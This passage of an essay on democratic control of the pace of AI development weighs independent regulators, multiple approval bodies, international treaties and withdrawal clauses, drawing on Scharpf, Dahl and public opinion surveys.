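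An independent regulator could adjust the pace as the evidence changed. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, note Scharpf's point that democracies justifiably delegate decisions to constitutional courts, central banks and technical agencies. Congress could set the level of risk it would accept and let a regulator decide how quickly companies may proceed, much as a legislature can set an inflation target and let the central bank choose the interest rate. Scharpf thinks such independence is compatible with democracy because legislators can revoke it by ordinary law if the agency keeps defying the majority. But the regulator would need to understand AI. In 2023, according to Dreksler and colleagues, 63% of the American public and 66% of the British public doubted that government regulators understood emerging technologies well enough.

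Adding checks prevents abuse but makes it harder to act. If three bodies must all approve a decision, and each independently does so 80% of the time, all three will approve only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 51\%$). The rest of the time, companies have to wait if they need this approval to train a new model, but can go ahead if officials need it to stop them. The rule for what happens without unanimous approval may therefore affect AI's pace more than who sits on each body.

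International agreement could slow several countries at once, but it is the hardest option for ordinary people to control. Dahl's *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) concludes that they cannot. Americans could vote out a president who signed a bad AI treaty, but they would have no vote on the Chinese officials who interpreted it. Sargent and colleagues found that more Americans would trust a multinational or public-private partnership to run advanced AI than would trust the US government alone, but this falls far short of showing that they would accept such a body's orders. Many people also doubt that countries could cooperate effectively on AI safety, including 58% of British adults in a survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues.

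The right to leave protects each country if others abuse the treaty, but it also weakens the treaty. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Under an AI treaty with the same clause, a government could halt its companies' AI development for years, give notice and let them resume three months later. A longer notice period would give the other members more time to respond, but it would also bind a country's voters for longer to a pace they no longer wanted.
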